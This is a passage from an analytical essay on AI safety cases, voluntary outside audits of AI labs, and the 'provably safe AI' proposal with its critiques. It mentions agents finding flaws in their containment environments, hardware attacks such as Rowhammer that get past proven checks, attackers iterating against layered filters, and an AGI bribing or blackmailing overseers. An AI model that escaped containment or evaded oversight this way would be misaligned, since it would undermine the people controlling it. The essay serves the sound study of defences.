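OpenAI has since gone further. Under Control Room, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, according to The Insider. In November, OpenAI announced that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. This fills much of the gap, although a safety review isn't necessarily a full safety case.

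InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies across the industry to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. They would define the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

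thezvi calls the September list a good set of aspirations but doesn't think that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that it relies on listing risks, the same problem the airline had with its false warrant. He also wants an attempt at forbidden behaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and the next safeguard may not hold.

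Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay by David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned. He makes the broader criticism that AI laboratories have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation, and that OpenAI tends to fix problems only after they appear. The September proposal partly fits his description, since it followed two serious incidents. Its three vetoes also belong to people at the same company, who all feel the same pressure to release the next model, and an outside auditor would feel less of it.

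### Which outside audits the law requires

The law requires few outside audits of AI agents, and most of those that took place at AI laboratories in 2026 were voluntary.

| Outside check | Status |
|---|---|
| Assessment by an approved body of some high-risk AI in the EU, such as a safety component in a lift | Required by the AI Act once the postponed high-risk rules apply |
| Yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools in New York City | Required by law |
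| Evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models by the European Commission or its experts | The Commission has the power but does not have to use it |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood | Voluntary |
| Assessments at OpenAI by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Voluntary |

Many high-risk systems under the AI Act need only an assessment by their own provider, and Article 14's duty of human oversight doesn't by itself require an outside auditor. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor.

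The voluntary audits have given outsiders unusual access, but on the company's terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November are somewhat better. Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any omissions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes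 the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

The law probably doesn't require an audit of the airline's booking agent unless the airline also uses it to hire staff in New York. However, EU cybersecurity law lets national authorities order security audits of large airlines, which could include the agent's software. If the airline hires an auditor voluntarily, the contract should let the auditor choose which bookings to examine, publish unfavourable findings, and return to check the fixes.

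## Whether proof is the only route to safe agents

In a safety case, proof is one kind of evidence alongside tests, monitoring and human authority. Tegmark and Omohundro claim much more for it. Their title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Their argument has five premises:

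1. A capable enough adversary will find and exploit any weakness that no proof rules out.
2. No intelligence, however great, can do what is provably impossible.
3. AI can find the necessary proofs, and small, cheap checkers can confirm them.
4. People can model the relevant digital, physical and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them.
5. Computers and dangerous machines everywhere can have hardware that refuses to act without a proof.

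Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes conclude that proof is the only path that guarantees safety, which is almost true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Elsewhere they say proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk, such as human extinction. That is a prediction, and it could be false even if every proof is valid.

### Provable contracts and compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro define a provable contract as secure hardware that checks that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. The idea extends smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically when certain conditions hold. Provably compliant hardware is equipment governed by a provable contract. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most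 AI) that runs only proof-carrying code. A provable meta-contract controls how people create and change other contracts, for example by setting the voting rules.

Omohundro has suggested a contract for machines that make DNA to order. It might work as follows:

1. A public body examines a DNA sequence and, if it approves, adds a digital signature.
2. A customer sends the sequence and the signature to the machine.
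3. A secure chip in the machine checks that the signature is valid for exactly this sequence, and only then lets the machine run.
4. If sensors detect someone tampering with the chip, it erases its secret keys and the machine stops working.

Engineers would have to prove that the machine makes only signed sequences. Checking a signature requires no progress in microbiology, but whether the signed sequences are harmless depends on the public body. The 2023 paper's standard is higher because it requires designs that are provably safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

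### Whether attackers find every weakness

Tegmark and Omohundro support their first premise with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, at least one situation fits the axioms and violates the property. They add that computers have finitely many states, and infer that there must be a real way to violate the property and that a powerful AI may well find it.

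This is correct for a computer that is isolated and completely described. In principle, someone could list every state it can reach, and if none were unsafe, the list would be a proof. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. For an agent that deals with the outside world, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out. If the airline's description doesn't mention when hotels lock their doors, nobody can prove from it that a passenger who arrives at 2 a.m. will get in, even if every hotel has a night porter.

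A weakness can also exist but be impractical to exploit. A lucky guess at a 128-bit digital key would let an attacker in, so nobody can prove that outsiders never get in. But trying every key would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second.

The proposed hardware also relies on unproved assumptions. Most digital signatures are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which mathematicians believe but haven't proved. Omohundro acknowledges this and suggests adding such beliefs to the axioms, but as few as possible. This is sensible, but if attackers really found every weakness that no proof rules out, they could also forge the signatures on DNA orders.

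The premise is more convincing as a warning about the future. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* cites a project in which AI agents found 15 previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of large software projects. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in the environments meant to contain the agents. As such searches get easier, it becomes riskier to assume that nobody will find a particular flaw.

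### What "provably impossible" covers

However intelligent an agent is, it cannot get a €400 refund through a permission check that correctly rejects refunds above €300. But a proof that the check is correct applies to a mathematical description of it, and the real computer may differ from that description.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a safety proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro replies that the known laws have held in every test at energies up to about 100 billion electron volts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. The Large Hadron Collider reaches higher energies, but it needs 27 kilometres of magnets. An AI system is therefore unlikely to escape by using unknown physics.

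Known physics is a bigger problem. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until bits in neighbouring cells flip. Suppose an attacker's program runs on the same computer as the airline's permission check and flips the bit that records whether the passenger has a usable replacement. The check then lets the agent cancel her seat. The proof is still valid, but it covers only ones and zeros, not electrical interference between memory cells.

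Omohundro proposes having AI write programs that provably never use the dangerous patterns of memory access. This would work if engineers knew all the dangerous patterns and every program on the computer came with such a proof. It wouldn't help against another attack that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door.

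### Whether AI can help in time

Later results have supported the premise that AI can find proofs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in one large collection. AI systems have since proved thousands of lemmas about software without expert help.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make the search for proofs manageable by splitting long proofs into parts. If each step has two options, there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-step proofs, but searching for two 20-step halves separately leaves only about 2.1 million possibilities. The AI system still has to find the right halfway point. People don't have to understand the finished proof, only the specification and the checker, which AI must not write.

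Young claims that even simple forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Like Yao's, this is a worst-case result. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, a separate program does the checking quickly.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but argues that it will come too late to help with the harder work of modelling the world and writing specifications. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without getting close to the models that strong guarantees would require. Dickson takes AGI to be about as capable as a human expert, so he doubts that even a great many AGIs would be enough. If the work requires a superintelligence, dangerous systems will exist before the proofs do.

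Extra labour could do more than this implies. A million copies of an expert-level system working around the clock would put in 24 million hours a day. But extra hours of thought cannot replace data, and an infection takes just as long to observe no matter who studies the results. Dickson's argument is therefore stronger for biology than for software.

Tegmark and Omohundro have a similar worry about timing. They concede that a system may need to be an AGI before it can rewrite its own knowledge as ordinary code. They hope a different AI system could extract that knowledge earlier through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings.

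### Ordinary requests to someone else's server

Dickson's main examples of things too complicated to model are human bodies and societies. In the discussion of his post, a supporter of proof-carrying code raised a case that involves only software. A program sends a series of ordinary, permitted requests to a server running an old version of the database software MySQL, and the series happens to trigger a fault that nobody knows about. What could anyone have proved about the program to prevent this?

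Suppose the airline's agent extends a hotel booking, shortens it and extends it again as the forecast changes. The hotel permits each request, but on its server this sequence deletes every other guest's booking. The airline could consider four specifications:

| Specification for the agent | Problem |
|---|---|
| It sends nothing to outside systems | It can't book hotels |
| It sends only requests that the hotel permits | The hotel permitted all three requests |
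| It sends only sequences that somebody has tested | Five types of request make 9.8 million sequences of ten, which would take 113 days to test at one a second |
| It never damages another system | Proving this requires the exact code of every system it contacts |

Only the last specification rules out the damage without making the agent useless, and nobody can prove that the agent meets it. Even the 113 days of testing would cover only one hotel and leave out requests that other customers send in between.

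Omohundro's answer to attacks by AI is to secure the infrastructure instead. Here, the hotel would prove that no series of requests from one customer can change another guest's booking. Because this specification doesn't mention the airline's agent, a single proof would cover every agent that contacts the server, including hostile ones, and would fully prevent this kind of damage on this server. Such a proof is also much more realistic than proving the agent harmless.

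However, the hotel now has to do the work, and the airline can't force it to. If the airline uses 5,000 hotels and 99% of them have such a proof, 50 don't. The airline could have the agent make only simple new bookings at those 50 and leave changes to a clerk.

Securing the other side also works only for things people can redesign, which excludes passengers and human bodies. Vaccines protect the body in a similar way, but mostly against one disease at a time.

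Proving that a design follows established safety rules may not be enough either. Omohundro notes that engineers have rules for building bridges that rarely fall down, and suggests software could prove that a new design obeys them. A critic replied that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A saboteur could probably follow every rule and still design a bridge that collapses.

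### Getting the hardware everywhere

The final premise is that hardware everywhere can refuse to run programs that lack proofs. This would be very expensive. Tegmark and Omohundro put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Almost anyone would pay that for survival, but it is unclear how much of the risk the money would remove, and Tegmark and Omohundro don't estimate it.

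Existing equipment would also stay in use for years. Omohundro notes that Meta has reported over a billion downloads of its open Llama models, which people can modify on ordinary home computers. If one download in a million led to serious misuse, there would be 1,000 cases. He argues that harm usually comes from what a model does in the world, not from running it, so companies could place checks where models act. For example, social networks, email providers and drone makers could refuse AI systems that lack a reliable record of where they came from.

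This plan is much more practical, because each check is useful even if others are missing. But it no longer provides a guarantee, since attackers can look for a service that doesn't check.

Some people will deliberately stay outside the scheme. A government could make its own chips, or a company could hide a data centre. They would have more reason to do so if provable programs performed worse than neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro think provable programs needn't perform worse, because neural networks are special in how they learn, and ordinary code could run what they have learned just as efficiently. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The evidence so far favours him, because nobody has rewritten a frontier language model as verified code. Omohundro calls hidden AI systems a potentially huge problem. His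 long-term design requires every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that infrastructure exists to be the most dangerous.

Even buyers who want to follow the rules would struggle to check that they had. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson imagines a DNA machine that comes with a valid proof. The buyer still has to establish that this is the machine the proof describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. That could mean taking the machine apart and obtaining confidential designs, which would create new security risks. Checking a chatbot is even harder because the user can't see what is running at the other end. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which he doesn't expect leading AI companies to accept. OpenAI has since let in outside assessors, but with much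 less access than those inspections would require.

A secure chip can help by computing a digital fingerprint of the program it is running and signing that fingerprint. A passenger's phone could then check that the airline was running the program that the proof covers. But the chip has to be genuine, and Omohundro warns that someone with physical access to a device can probe and alter it with tools such as electron microscopes. Inspectors would still have to check the chips and the factories that make them.

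### Who would set the rules

If the scheme did work everywhere, it would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Tegmark and Omohundro describe GPUs that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. If the tokens expired quickly, a regulator could shut down every AI system that depended on them by ceasing to issue them. If they lasted an hour, every airline's agent would stop within the hour, whether the regulator had found a real danger, made a mistake or been hacked.

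Tegmark and Omohundro also want enforcement to be automatic, so that compliance doesn't depend on fear of the courts. That is an advantage if the rule is good. But suppose a government bans refunds to people of a certain nationality. Today, a clerk could refuse to apply the ban, and the airline could challenge it in court before obeying. Compliant hardware would block the payment until somebody changed the rule.

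Meta-contracts are supposed to control such changes, but voting rules involve a trade-off. Suppose 12 people hold keys and nine must agree to any change. An attacker has to corrupt nine of them to introduce a bad rule, but only four to stop the others from fixing one. If seven votes are enough, the attacker needs seven and six. With 12 keyholders, the two numbers always add up to 13, so making one attack harder makes the other easier.

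Omohundro thinks keeping humans in the loop is ineffective and possibly dangerous, because people think too slowly and an AGI could bribe or blackmail them. He would rather have humans set rules in advance that technology then enforces. Such rules have the same advantages as the airline's refund limit. But an AGI could also bribe or blackmail the people who write the rules, and would gain much more by doing so, because their decisions would apply everywhere.

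Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. But they leave the design of safe governance as an open research problem, and without such governance their scheme could make an abuse of power very hard to reverse.

### Layered defences

A company can use several imperfect barriers instead of relying on one perfect one. Hatfield-Dodds recommends this kind of threat modelling, which looks for threats that get past all of the barriers.

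Suppose 1,000 forged emails a year ask the airline for refunds. A filter stops 90% of them, the permission check stops 95% of the rest, and a clerk catches 60% of those that remain. Two get through. The airline has a month to improve this and could do one of two things:

- It could call the phone number on the booking before paying. If this stops 80% of the remaining forgeries, the number that get through falls from 2 to 0.4 a year.
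- It could prove that the permission check's code has no bugs. If bugs cause one in five of the check's misses and missing rules cause the rest, the number falls from 2 to 1.6.

On these numbers, the phone call is clearly better. Threat modelling would show this, but a team that had already decided to prove something might never make the comparison.

The calculation works for ordinary fraudsters but not for a capable attacker, who will keep changing the email until it gets through. If each version has a 0.2% chance, 1,500 versions give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. With the phone call, the attacker needs about 7,500 versions for the same chance, which is very little extra work for an AI system. But a correctly enforced €300 limit on each refund holds however many times the attacker tries.

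Failed attempts can alert the airline's staff, though. If each one has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that 1,500 go unnoticed is about one in 3.5 million. A clever attacker would therefore practise in private on copies of the filter and the check. They can't copy the clerk or the passenger's phone, so layers that work in different ways are much harder to practise against. Such layers still don't guarantee safety, and one successful attack may be enough if the harm is irreversible.

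Omohundro also recommends layers of protection against physical failures. In 2024, a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A critic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. Omohundro replied that people can't prevent physical failures in general, but can put a limit on their probability and reduce the damage. His suggestions included an anchor that drops automatically and tugboats to guide risky departures. Engineers could prove things about the anchor's software, but the anchor itself is a backup in case the engines fail.

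### Three possible conclusions

The premises could support three different conclusions.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Proof is necessary | Capable attackers find every weakness that no proof rules out, and no other defence stops them |
| Proof is sufficient | The specification covers every serious harm, the model matches the world, and hardware everywhere enforces the rules |
| Proof is worth having where it is cheap | AI or people can find the proof at low cost, and the model is accurate for the part in question |

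The 128-bit key shows that proof isn't strictly necessary for safety. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to the approval of new medicines, but drug companies use clinical trials, not mathematical proofs, to show that a medicine is safe enough. Trials work because a disease, unlike an attacker, doesn't study them to find a way around the results. So a weaker claim is quite plausible: tests alone aren't enough where a capable attacker can try repeatedly and one success would be catastrophic.

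The claim that proof is sufficient needs the most support. Among other things, it requires a complete specification, which isn't one of the five premises. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code to prevent unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. If so, engineers could have correctly proved that no missile would launch without the code, but anyone who guessed it could still have got past the lock.

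The case for easy proofs doesn't depend on a perfect model of the world or on new hardware in every country. An airline can prove that its payment check respects the fare even if no other airline proves the same of its own. Dickson also thinks it will be worth verifying the code of powerful AI systems, especially as they may soon run power plants and water treatment works.
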